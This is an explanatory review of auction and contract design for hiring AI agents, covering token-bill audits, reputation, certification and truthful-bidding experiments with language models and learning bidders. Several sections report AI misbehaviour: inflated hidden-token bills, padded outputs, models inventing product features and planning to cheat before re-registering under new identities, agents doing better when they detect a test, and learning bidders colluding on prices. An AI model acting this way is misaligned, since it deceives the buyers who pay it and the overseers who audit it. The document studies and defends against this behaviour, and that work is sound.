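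A fixed price works best for a job that the buyer can describe fully. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) examined private building contracts in Northern California and suggested that auctions may perform poorly when projects are complex, designs are incomplete and bidders are few. For such work, the buyer can reimburse the contractor's actual costs and add a fee. This reduces haggling over changes, but an agent can win with a low quote at no risk, because the buyer covers the difference. US federal agencies address this problem in cost-reimbursement contracts through cost-realism analysis. They estimate what each bidder's work will probably cost and compare those estimates instead of the quotes.

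### Checking bids when costs are metered

Checking a bid against likely costs should be much easier for agents' work than for roadworks. A platform with records of past jobs needs only seconds to compare a quote with the agent's usual token use, and it can spread the expense of building the check over all its buyers. Decarolis recommended a similar arrangement for Italy, with a central office checking bids for many small administrations.

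The check still has to allow for the wide variation in token use between attempts at the same task. A provider that runs its own model may also pay far less per token than the list price, and an agent that has already solved a similar problem may need very few tokens. Automatically rejecting low bids would exclude both.

Under Article 69 of EU Directive 2014/24, a public buyer must ask for an explanation if a bid looks abnormally low, and can generally reject it only if the answer doesn't account for the price. Italy's rules after 2006 gave firms at least 15 days for a written justification, 5 days to answer follow-up questions and 3 days before a hearing. An agent could reply in seconds. But a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any price, so the buyer should ask for evidence that is harder to invent, such as the platform's logs of similar jobs.

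Renegotiation may also be a smaller threat with AI agents than in construction, where a city can't easily change contractors once a road is half built. If an agent demands more money after ten minutes, the buyer can give the task to the runner-up. But on a job that lasts for days, the agent may have built up enough unfinished work to gain the same kind of leverage as a contractor.

### Auditing the token bill

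Reimbursing an agent's costs lets it cheat by overstating them after the work is done. Under the version of Porter's rule that repays actual costs and adds a 5% share, A expects to make 2.5 cents per job. Overstating its $2 token bill by 10 cents would raise that to about 12 cents.

Buyers often can't count the tokens themselves, because reasoning models produce long hidden reasoning before they answer and providers charge for it as output. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) shows one request with 2,624 hidden tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that providers could inflate both the number of hidden tokens and the number of calls to a model.

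Even visible text has no single correct token count, because a model can split the same words into tokens in different ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) showed that charging per token therefore rewards misreporting, and that only prices proportional to the number of characters remove this incentive. Buyers can check the number of characters only in text they can see.

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test that accumulates small discrepancies in reported token counts. The auditor starts with a score of 1. For each output, it estimates how many tokens the model would normally use for that text and subtracts this from the reported number. It multiplies the difference by a small weight, adds 1, and multiplies the score by the result. With a weight of 0.05, a steady excess of two tokens raises the score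 by 10% each time, so the score passes 20 after 32 outputs. An honest provider has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor flags any provider that does. In experiments, the test caught dishonest reporting within about 70 outputs. But the auditor needs the model's next-token probabilities, which the provider of a closed model would have to share.

*Predictive Auditing* compares the bill for hidden tokens with an estimate of how much reasoning the task should have needed. But *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that providers can defeat audits that rely on evidence they supply, so an auditor needs independent evidence.

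A bill can also be accurate and still too high, if the provider secretly makes the model write more than needed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, test for this by sending each question twice, once normally and once with an added push toward a longer answer. The push lengthens an honest service's answers much more than those of a service that already pads them. The test detected 85.1% of cases of padding on average, with false alarms below 2%, and flagged 7 of 15 real services. A flag doesn't prove fraud, because a provider might have asked for longer answers because it thought they were better.

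When an agent makes many calls through an intermediary, the buyer also has to know that each charge belongs to a real call. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the buyer signs limits on calls and spending, and the companies involved sign a record each time they pass a call on. An auditor then matches every accepted call to exactly one receipt, which exposes double billing and missing calls. In tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted attacks, and the version with signed receipts added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. The system can show that a call took place and was charged correctly, but an agent can still waste tokens within its limits, and only under a fixed price does the agent pay for that waste itself.

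## Weighing bids by past performance and independent checks

The logs that help a platform check an agent's prices can also replace the agent's own estimate of its chance of success. If the platform knows how often B has completed similar jobs, it doesn't need B's estimate.

### Scoring price and quality together

A scoring auction combines price and quality into one number, and the best score wins. Che (1993), in *Design Competition Through Multidimensional Auctions*, analyzed auctions where bidders offer a design as well as a price. The winner must deliver exactly what it offered under a first-score rule, but only has to match the best losing score under a second-score rule. Che showed that a buyer who scores quality at its full value pays too much for it, and does better by announcing a rule that gives quality less weight. This gives up some efficiency, as a reserve price does.

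Che assumed that the buyer could hold the winner to the quality it promised. This works for a radar's range, but one job can't show whether an agent had a 0.95 chance of success. A task auction can avoid this problem by taking quality from the agent's record.

Suppose the platform scores each bid as $10 times the agent's past success rate, minus its price. A completed 18 of its last 20 jobs, B completed 10 and C completed 19. If each agent asks for its cost, A scores $7, C scores $6.50 and B scores $4, whatever B claims about itself. Under the second-score rule, A wins and receives $2.50. No agent can change its record during the auction, so asking for its cost is still its best choice in that auction.

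The formula has to reflect what the task is worth. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* multiplies reputation to the power 0.6 by price to the power −0.4, then adds random noise. Without the noise, A would score 0.71, B 0.66 and C 0.62. If the powers were 0.5 and −0.5, B would wrongly beat A by 0.71 to 0.67.

### How many past jobs the buyer needs

A short record can mislead the buyer, for example when the buyer sets a pass mark to separate agents with a 0.95 chance of success from agents with a 0.5 chance.

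| Past jobs | Successes needed | 0.5 agent passes | 0.95 agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 2.3% |
| 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| 11 | 9 | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Eleven jobs are enough to keep both errors below 5%. Telling a 0.90 agent from a 0.95 agent with the same confidence would take roughly 300 jobs. The smaller difference also matters less, because choosing C instead of A loses 50 cents of surplus, while choosing B loses $3.

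The risk grows with the number of bidders. If 20 agents like B each have 11 past jobs, there is about an even chance that at least one has 9 or more successes. The buyer can reduce this risk by pulling short records toward the market average, as *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* does. If the average success rate is 0.7 and the platform adds the equivalent of five average jobs to each record, 9 successes out of 11 count as a success rate of 0.78 instead of 0.82.

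That simulation also gives older results less weight. In one set-up, a result loses 15% of its weight with each newer one. This helps when agents change quickly, but at that rate an agent's record is only about as precise as a plain average of its last 12 jobs, however long it has worked.

### Agora

A success rate over past jobs doesn't show which new jobs an agent can do. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, therefore kept the agents' own estimates but corrected them before choosing a winner. Their system works in five steps:

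1. A language model splits the request into at most four steps and merges those that are closely linked.
2. Each eligible agent states its confidence, from 0 to 1, that it can do a given piece of work.
3. A calibrator converts this number into a success rate. It learned the conversion from results on public benchmarks, with separate corrections for different kinds of task. If reliable feedback is available, a second calibrator keeps adjusting the conversion.
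4. The system calculates a bid for each agent, and the highest bid wins.
5. The winners do their parts, and the system combines them into an answer.

The bid formula is

b = p^γ − β × C

Here p is the calibrated confidence, and γ is an exponent between 0 and 1 that narrows the gaps between high estimates. C is a cost between 0 and 1, based on the model's token prices and speed. C leaves out how many tokens the job will take, so a model that uses many tokens can look cheaper than it is.

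The cost sensitivity, β, sets how much the buyer cares about cost. Suppose γ is 1, one agent has a calibrated confidence of 0.9 and a cost of 0.8, and another has a confidence of 0.8 and a cost of 0.2. The first agent wins by 0.82 to 0.78 when β is 0.1, but the second wins by 0.70 to 0.50 when β is 0.5. On MathVision, a test of visual mathematics, raising β from 0.001 to 0.5 increased the cheaper model's share of the work from 21.5% to 78.5% and lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 51.1%.

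Each auction had a small pool of candidate models, typically one stronger and one weaker. The table compares the accuracy of the better single model with that of the auction, with and without calibration.

| Benchmark | Single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
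| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the auction with raw confidence did worse than using only the better model. Calibration helped on all five, though little on SciCode, where the calibrator was trained on competitive programming instead of scientific code. The gain on AIME was about one problem out of 30.

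Some of the improvement also came from splitting up the questions. On MMLU-Pro, this planning step alone raised accuracy from 68.1% to 70.0%. The full system reached 71.9%, but only when the second calibrator was told which answers were correct. Without that feedback, it scored 70.7%, so the auction added only 0.7 percentage points to planning alone.

Agora corrects agents' reports by computation but gives agents no incentive to be honest. It has no payment rule, and the models in the experiments gained nothing by winning. A paid agent could report 0.99 every time. The default calibrator would convert that number to the success rate that went with it when the model had nothing to gain. A calibrator that kept learning would eventually convert 0.99 to the agent's average success rate. The agent would then no longer look better than it is, but the buyer would learn nothing from its reports about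 individual tasks.

The platform can also predict success without asking the agent. In the IEMAS system, Liu and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each agent on its observed results, using features such as the length of the request and the agent's current workload. An agent can skew these predictions only through its performance, not its claims. But the predictor lacks information the agent has about itself, such as which data its operator has supplied.

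### What simulations of reputation assume

A reputation system turns records into scores that affect who gets future work. In *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 agents over 50 rounds and assigned tasks by skill, reputation and workload. The success rate rose from 80% to 94%. But the simulator calculated an agent's chance of success from the same skill profile that the agent had declared, so an agent that falsely claimed a skill would have performed as if it had that skill. Reputation can't have affected the assignments much either, because every agent's score started at 0.50 and finished between 0.43 and 0.56.

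*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) measured the effect of reputation separately. Over five runs of 150 tasks, agents chosen for their capabilities alone succeeded 89.1% of the time. The rate was 90.4% when reputation was also considered, but success rates typically varied by about 2 points between runs, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The full system, which also balanced workloads, rewarded good results and penalized suspicious behavior, reached 93.3%.

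Neither result shows whether a bad reputation makes a dishonest agent more honest. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested this with language models that wrote product listings for competing merchants. Even when told to be honest, the models invented 63 to 80% of the features they added. The platform could see only customer complaints, some of them mistaken. After each round, it lowered a merchant's reputation by

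c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the complaint rate, r is the current reputation, and c sets the overall severity. The allowance τ, about 7.5%, offsets the mistaken complaints that honest merchants also receive. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty for the same excess of complaints 4.6 times as large for a top-rated merchant as for one with no reputation, on the assumption that buyers check trusted merchants less. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, 96% under two standard reputation rules, and 89% under this rule without the allowance.

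The penalty protected buyers by moving sales away from dishonest merchants, but on its own it barely changed what the models wrote. The share of invented features fell substantially only when a prompt after each fall in reputation told the models to reconsider what might have caused it. The drop was 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. A platform can't count on this improvement in a task auction, because the provider controls the agent's prompt, so the platform should treat reputation mainly as a way to choose better agents.

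### Capability listings as a market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how hidden quality can ruin a market. If buyers of used cars can't tell good cars from bad ones, they will pay only for average quality. Owners of good cars then keep them, so the average falls and buyers offer even less.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies this argument to agents. Suppose half the agents in a market complete 92% of their jobs and the rest complete 55%, but all publish the same listing. A $10 task is then worth $7.35 to the buyer on average. If the reliable agents need $8 to cover their costs, they leave, and the expected value falls to $5.50. The agents that stay have no reason to spend money on becoming more reliable, because buyers can't see the difference.

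The argument applies to listings that nobody can verify. A reliable agent can still earn more than an unreliable one if the buyer pays by outcome or keeps records. Mittal's proposed "trust layer" is meant to supply the missing evidence, and has three parts:

- **Evidence with each listing.** The agent publishes its success rate on a named test, with the date, sample size, model version and an expiry date.
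- **Independent tests.** Buyers send tasks with known answers, or a third party tests the agent and signs a certificate.
- **Reputation.** Results from real jobs update the agent's score, and old evidence expires when the underlying model changes.

Mittal proved that a certificate can separate reliable agents from unreliable ones if it is worth buying only for the reliable ones. For example, if being recognized as reliable earns an agent an extra $370 and a certificate costs a reliable agent $100, the certificate separates them only if it would cost an unreliable agent more than $370. Mittal's simulation matched the proof, but it used invented success rates and costs and no real agents.

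Third-party certification saves money because many buyers can share one test. If 100 buyers each tested C on 11 trial tasks at $3 per task, they would spend $3,300, while a single tester would spend $33. But a tester might favor the agents that pay it. Mittal suggests that testers publish reproducible transcripts and post a bond, which they lose if a repeat test shows that their results were inflated. Repeat tests would catch invented results more easily than they would catch a biased choice of tasks.

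### Newcomers and abandoned identities

New agents have no record, and any starting score creates a problem. If the platform assumes that a newcomer has a 0.5 chance of success, an agent as good as A can't win even by working for free, because its score would be $5 against A's $7. If the platform assumes average quality, agents with bad records can improve their scores by registering again. This would be easy on the NEAR market, where registration takes a single step.

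Suppose the platform believes newcomers' claims until they have completed 11 jobs. B claims a 0.95 chance of success under the ordinary second-price rule and earns $1.50 per job, or $16.50 before it has to change its name. Buyers lose $44 over those 11 jobs compared with hiring A. An entry fee of $16.50 would remove B's gain, but A earns only 50 cents per job and would need 33 jobs to recover it.

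Paid trial tasks are easier on honest newcomers. Eleven of them would cost the platform about $22 for an agent like A. With a pass mark of nine, such an agent would still fail 9% of the time, so the platform should allow a second attempt or use a longer test.

Language models do consider abandoning bad records. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, questioned GPT-4o sellers in a simulated goods market with public ratings. On average, 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity, and 43% to exploit the early period before ratings appeared. All of them planned to cheat before leaving. These are stated intentions, which may differ from what the sellers would do. Human sellers behave similarly, though. Lei and colleagues cite a finding that negative feedback for eBay sellers rises by 44% before they leave.

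A deposit can still deter cheating when an agent no longer cares about its reputation. In the same simulation, a seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one. Sellers could back a warranty with $8, which a cheated buyer could collect by paying $1 for a check. Cheating under warranty is therefore less profitable than honesty if buyers check more than a quarter of false claims. Warranties cut deceptive sales from an average of 46 per run to 14, but made little difference when the researchers told sellers that a price war was under way. In task auctions, the platform could hold an agent's deposit until buyers have checked its last job.

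### Records made on easy tasks

An agent can build a good record on easy jobs and then bid for hard ones, with or without intending to deceive. Claude Opus 4.5's record on MarketBench, for example, would have badly misled a buyer with tasks like those in SWE-bench Pro, where the model succeeded only a third as often.

The platform can keep separate records for each type and difficulty of task, or compare each result with how other agents did on similar work. Separate records are shorter, however. An agent with 110 past jobs spread evenly over ten categories has only 11 in each.

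Separate records also let more agents win work. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, one highly rated agent could dominate the market when there was only one type of task, because it could do many jobs at once. With 64 types, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, fell from 0.70 to 0.24.

### Models that change after certification

A provider can pass a test with an expensive model and then switch to a cheaper one. An update made in good faith may also make the model worse at some tasks. Mittal proposes that all earlier evidence expire when the model version changes. But if this rule relies on providers to report changes, it rewards those who don't report them. An honest provider that updates A every week would pay $22 for new trial tasks each time, while a dishonest one would keep its old certificate.

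The platform therefore needs to look for sudden drops in performance. If automated tests judge every job, a fall from 0.95 to 0.5 should become clear within about 11 jobs. Where the buyer can't easily judge the work, the platform can check a random sample. If it checks one job in 20, it needs 220 jobs to collect 11 results. If an expert review costs $5, these checks would add an average of 25 cents per job. Checking every job would add $5 per job, half of what the task is worth.

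Hosting the agent would let the platform see which model is running. But many providers would probably refuse to hand over their software, and the platform would have to pay for the computing power or charge the providers for it.

### Agents that perform differently when tested

A test can also fail if the agent recognizes it. The agent might use a stronger model or check its work more carefully during the test, then do less on ordinary jobs to save money. Public benchmarks are especially easy to recognize, and a provider can train its agent on them. Secret tasks sent through ordinary buyer accounts are harder to spot, but the provider can save each task it receives, so the platform has to keep writing new ones.

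Random audits of real work avoid this problem if the platform chooses which jobs to check after the agent has delivered them, because the agent then can't save its best effort for the audited jobs. The auditor must still be able to tell good work from bad, and a second language model may miss the same errors as the first. For work without a reliable automatic test, the platform may have to pay a human expert or have someone else do the job again.

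## Testing whether learning agents bid truthfully under each rule

A truthful rule makes honesty an agent's best choice, but the agent may still bid dishonestly. A language model may bid out of habit as it would in another kind of auction, or follow a prompt to protect its margin. An agent that learns from its profits may never learn to bid honestly, because under the second-price rule an honest bid often earns as much as a dishonest one, as in the earlier example of an agent with a cost of $0.40.

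### A test with assigned costs

On a real task, a false bid may only reflect a bad forecast. A platform that wants to test honesty should therefore assign the costs itself:

1. It draws a cost at random for each agent and tells the agent what it is.
2. It runs auctions with the same costs and the same agents under each rule, changing only the description of the rule.
3. It records how far each bid is from the agent's cost, whether the cheapest agent won, and how much the buyer paid.

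All three measurements are necessary. Suppose agents with costs of $2, $3 and $5 bid $2.50, $2.80 and $5 under the second-price rule. The cheapest agent wins, so the result is efficient. The bids are 10 cents too high on average, because the second agent's underbid partly cancels the first agent's overbid, but the average size of the error is 23 cents. The buyer pays $2.80 instead of the $3 it would have paid if every agent had bid its true cost.

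The test should include the first-price rule, even though honesty isn't the best choice there. An agent that asks for exactly its cost under both rules looks honest under the second-price rule but makes no profit under the first-price rule, so it is probably not responding to incentives.

### Sealed bids and clock auctions

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran a test of this kind with auctions that sold an item. Three bidders each received a private value between $0 and $49, and the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Bidding below value here corresponds to asking for more than cost in a task auction. The researchers deliberately chose older models that still made mistakes.

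They then replaced the sealed bids with an ascending clock. The price rose from zero in steps of 50 cents, and at each step the model either stayed in or dropped out. The last remaining bidder won and paid the price at which the second-to-last bidder had dropped out. The clock therefore gives the same result as the sealed auction if everyone is honest. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's value.

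| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid below their values on average in the sealed auction and came closer to them in the clock auction. Claude's average sealed bid was close to its average value only because its high and low bids canceled out. Its individual bids were off by about $2 on average.

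The clock is easier because it is what economists call obviously strategy-proof. A rule has this property if, at any point where an agent might stop being honest, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of deviating. The sealed second-price auction doesn't have it. An agent with a cost of $0.40 that bids honestly might earn nothing, while a bid of $0.60 might earn it $0.30. To see that honesty is still better, the agent has to compare the two bids separately for each bid the rival might make.

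The counterpart for a task auction is a descending clock. The buyer starts at its reserve price and lowers the offer step by step, and each agent says whether it would still do the job. The last agent left gets the job at the price where the second-last dropped out. An agent with a cost of $0.40 gets nothing if it leaves at $0.50, and it can't lose by staying in until the price reaches $0.40. Below that, it can't gain by staying. So the descending clock is obviously strategy-proof too.

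Zhu and colleagues tested only selling auctions, so it is an inference that the descending clock would also improve language models' bids. The logic is the same, but wording affects language models too. The clock also takes more queries. With a reserve price of $10 and steps of 50 cents, an agent with a cost of $2 would answer 18 questions by the time it dropped out.

### Prompts that help and prompts that harm

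The models' written plans suggest why they bid too low. GPT-4o, with a value of $34, planned to "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win", and bid $33.90. Bidding below value is sensible under the first-price rule but pointless under the second-price rule. When Zhu and colleagues varied the rule, GPT-4o stated an intention to bid below its value in 66% of its plans under the first-price rule and 68% under the second-price rule.

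They also added text to the instructions for the sealed auction. The table shows the average size of the error, in either direction, with and without some of these additions.

| Added text | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| An outline of what happens if the agent wins or loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| A statement that the bid decides whether the agent wins, not what it pays | $3.20 | $1.95 |
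| A statement that all bidders are rational and know this about each other | $3.16 | $2.13 |
| A request to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| A request to predict what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| An instruction to be risk-averse | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The first two additions were among the four comparisons that Zhu and colleagues treated as primary. Both improvements were statistically significant on that basis, but narrowly missed significance after a correction for all 20 prompts in the study. The request to consider the worst case had no detectable effect.

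A platform could easily add a sentence about payment to its rules, but it doesn't control what providers tell their agents. A provider that tells its agent to be cautious or to outguess its rivals may undo that sentence's benefit, and will probably lose money by doing so.

An agent's explanation is a poor substitute for its bids, and a platform that chose between these prompts by grading the agents' plans would have picked the wrong one. The statement about payment improved the bids, but none of the 600 plans written with it repeated the point. The request to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned worst cases from 2% to 43% without improving the bids.

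Stronger models needed little help. With the standard instructions, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were off by an average of only 3 cents. But two of them did much worse when the instructions described the same rule differently, telling bidders that the highest rival bid would be their "price to win" and that they would pay this price if they bid more. Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24. The GPT-5 models were unaffected.

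Claude Sonnet 5 had often correctly calculated the best bid for a first-price auction, which is two-thirds of the item's value with three bidders, but the auction used a different rule. The researchers had borrowed the "price to win" wording from work on making honesty easier to recognize, so a platform can't assume that a clearer description will help and should repeat the test whenever it changes the wording.

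### Efficient auctions with untruthful bids

An auction can pick the right winner even when the bids are false. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) designed message formats for negotiations and auctions over A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. They ran a second-price auction 30 times with each of two small Llama models. In each run, three agents with values such as 40, 65 and 90 submitted sealed bids.

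The agent with the highest value won every auction with both models. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, but Llama 3.1 8B's ranged from 75 to 100 and was honest only once. The next-highest value was 65, so even a bid of 75 was enough to win, which made this an easy test of efficiency. The results also cover only the winning bids, although the highest losing bid sets the payment under this rule.

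The software that reads the bids can introduce errors. Albayaydh and Zhao's program initially took the first number in each reply as the bid. Llama 4 Scout often numbered the steps of its reasoning, so it looked less honest than it was. Zhu and colleagues initially matched some clock-auction decisions to the wrong bidders, which made the stronger models' errors look about ten times as large as they were. Repeated trials can also contain less information than they seem to. In Zhu and colleagues' study, about 40% of the sealed-bid plans were exact copies of another plan by the same model for the same value.

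A rule's truthfulness in theory may also be a poor predictor of how language models behave. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) studied procedures that match participants, such as students and schools, without using money. The models reported their preferences honestly much more often than people had in comparable experiments. But procedures that make honesty the best choice did not always produce more honest reports than procedures that don't.

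### Q-learning agents under the first-price rule

Agents that learn by repetition can start with no understanding of the rules. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated bidders that used Q-learning, a simple method of learning from rewards. The agent keeps an estimate for each possible bid of the total profit it will lead to, now and later. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After each auction it updates the estimate for the bid it made:

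new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + γ × highest estimate)

The learning rate α, here 0.05, sets how quickly new results replace old ones. The discount factor γ, here 0.99, sets how much future profit counts.

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. Two learning agents competed for an item worth 1 to each of them, and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95. Under either rule, the competitive result is for both to bid 0.95. By the end, the average price was 0.95 under the second-price rule but 0.24 under the first-price rule.

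Q-learning responds only to profits, so the result applies exactly to a task auction where both agents have zero cost and the buyer pays at most $1. The buyer would pay 5 cents under the second-price rule and 76 cents under the first-price rule.

Suppose both agents ask for 70 cents under the first-price rule and share the jobs, so each makes 35 cents per auction on average. The price can then move in a cycle:

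1. One agent happens to try 60 cents. It wins every job and makes 60 cents per auction, so it keeps asking for 60.
2. The other agent now makes nothing at 70 cents. It tries other prices and eventually also settles on 60.
3. The agents share the jobs again, but each makes only 30 cents per auction. Their estimates for 60 cents fall, while their estimates for 70 cents still partly reflect the better times. Both go back to 70.

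Agents can return to high prices more easily under the first-price rule because a winner earns the most by asking for only slightly less than its rival. An agent that asks for 20 cents when its rival asks for 70 will learn to ask for 65. Under the second-price rule, it would receive 70 cents either way, so it has no reason to raise its price.

Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested whether the second-price rule works better because it has a single best strategy. Their results count against this explanation, because the agents also competed fully when the price was mostly the losing bid and partly the winning bid, even though honesty is no longer always best under that rule. In another test, they started second-price agents at a collusive price, and the agents returned to competition with enough random exploration.

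Bidding under the first-price rule also became competitive when the agents learned their rival's bid after each auction. They could then calculate what every possible bid would have earned, and they updated all their estimates at once. In the example, an agent would see that asking for 70 cents earns nothing while its rival asks for 60, so it would stop rating 70 as the better price. Google began giving advertisers similar information in 2019, when it moved its display-ad auctions to the first-price rule. However, the theory of repeated games suggests that bidders who see each other's bids can enforce collusion more easily.

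### Challenges to the Q-learning result

The collusive result depends on the details of the algorithm. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reviews studies of price-setting in which Q-learning agents stopped colluding when they explored enough, and notes that there is little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) describes the first-price loss as a result for identical Q-learning agents of a specific kind.

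In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023, revised March 2026), Rawat varied many conditions at once, such as the payment rule, the number of bidders and the learning settings. The simulations covered three kinds of bidding software, including contextual bandits, which predict the profit from each bid using information about the current auction, and budget pacing, which spreads a fixed budget over many auctions.

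| Bidding software | Effect of more bidders on average revenue | Rule with higher revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values | 11% | Almost no difference |
| Q-learning, related values | 12% | Second-price, slightly |
| Contextual bandits | Up to 29% | Second-price |
| Budget pacing | 18 to 27% | First-price |

In the first row, Rawat used the same kind of agents as Banchio and Skrzypacz but found almost no difference between the rules on average across the settings. The large gap that Banchio and Skrzypacz found therefore seems to depend on a particular set-up. Attracting more bidders helped in every experiment, so it is probably a safer way for a buyer to lower its prices than changing the payment rule. Agents that sell their work usually don't have a fixed budget to spend, so the last row is less relevant to task auctions.

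### Owners who misinform their own agents

The second-price rule has a different weakness when the learning agents have different costs. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied owners who each tell an agent what an item is worth and let it bid in a long series of auctions. The agents try to minimize regret, the difference between what the best single bid would have earned if made every time and what they actually earned. A common method, multiplicative weights, makes a bid more likely the more it would have earned in past auctions.

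In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, the item was worth 1 to one owner and 0.5 to the other. The first owner's agent won almost every auction, as it should, but paid an average of 0.27 instead of 0.5. In the equivalent task auction, with costs of zero and 50 cents and a price cap of $1, the buyer would pay 73 cents instead of 50.

This happens because, once its rival always asks for less than 50 cents, the losing agent earns nothing whether it asks for 50 cents, 75 cents or $1. It therefore doesn't learn to prefer any of these prices. It keeps asking for all of them, and its bids set the winner's payment.

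An owner can exploit this by lying to its own agent. Suppose your agent's cost is 60 cents and its rival's is 50 cents. If you tell your agent the truth, it always loses. If you tell it that its cost is zero, it behaves like the winner in the simulation and receives 73 cents on average, so you make 13 cents per job. The buyer pays that 73 cents instead of the 60 cents it would have paid if both agents had bid honestly, and the job goes to the more expensive agent.

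Kolumbus and Nisan found that under the first-price rule, owners gain nothing by reporting false costs to their agents. The cheaper agent learns to ask for slightly less than its rival's cost, so it wins at about the price that honest bidding would give under the second-price rule. When agents bid honestly under that rule, a false cost report doesn't help the owner either.

A platform can check for this problem by telling the same agent its true cost in some runs and a false cost in others, then using the true cost to calculate the owner's profit in both. If the owner earns more when the agent is given a false cost, owners have a reason to misinform their agents, and the platform will not be able to tell from an agent's code that its bids are dishonest.

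Kolumbus and Nisan proved the first-price result only for agents that rarely make bids with a poor average record, and only if their bidding settles into a stable pattern. Other regret-minimizing agents can keep prices high. Suppose two agents with no costs both ask for $1, 54 cents, 36 cents and 27 cents in turn, and share the jobs equally. Each makes about 27 cents per auction. Neither would do better with any single price, because asking for just under 54 cents every time, for example, would win only half the auctions. The buyer pays 54 cents on average for work that costs the agents nothing. The result also fails in some auctions with several prizes. When Kolumbus and Nisan simulated first-price auctions for two advertising slots, owners gained by misinforming their agents, and the seller's share of the total value fell to 11%.

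### Which learning algorithms compete

In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) identified a broader class of agents that compete: those that learn to avoid any action that has almost always earned less than some particular alternative. They proved that two such agents end up close to the competitive price in a market where the cheaper seller gets more customers, but not all of them. The class includes agents that use multiplicative weights, but not all agents that minimize regret.

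Q-learning is outside this class because it takes future profits into account. An agent can learn that undercutting its rival now leads to low prices later, and so accept less profit today. Nisan and Zerah expect sufficiently clever agents to plan ahead in this way too and be able to collude.

Their guarantee would not make the losing agent honest under the second-price rule. That agent earns nothing whether it bids honestly or higher, so neither bid does worse than the other.

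### Giving the losing agent something to learn from

Q-learning agents did badly under the first-price rule, while regret-minimizing agents did badly under the second-price rule. These results appear to conflict, but the experiments had different setups. Banchio and Skrzypacz gave both of their Q-learning agents the same value and at first told them only their own results, whereas Kolumbus and Nisan's regret-minimizing agents could work out what every bid would have earned. When the Q-learning agents got this information, they competed under the first-price rule as well.

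*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) proved that the losing agent's problem affects truthful auctions in general unless they involve some randomness. The runner-up never learns to bid honestly if the winner learns at least as fast as it does. Under the second-price rule, a runner-up that learns faster than the winner does become honest, because it still faces real competition while it learns.

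The problem also disappears if values change enough from one auction to the next. Aggarwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which bidders drew new values each time and learned to bid honestly. This is encouraging for task auctions because an agent's cost varies a lot between tasks, and the agent that loses one job may be the cheapest for the next. A test that gives each agent the same cost every time could therefore make the second-price rule look worse than it would be in practice. But if one agent is always the cheapest, its rivals will still have little to learn from.

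A buyer can add randomness to the rule so that an honest bid is strictly better than any other. For example, in 5% of auctions, the buyer could pick one of two agents at random, draw a price between zero and $1, and hire the agent at that price only if its bid was no higher. An agent with a cost of 50 cents that bids 70 would miss every offer in between. It would lose 2 cents on average each time the buyer picks it this way, or about a twentieth of a cent per auction. A learning agent can detect this small loss over many auctions.

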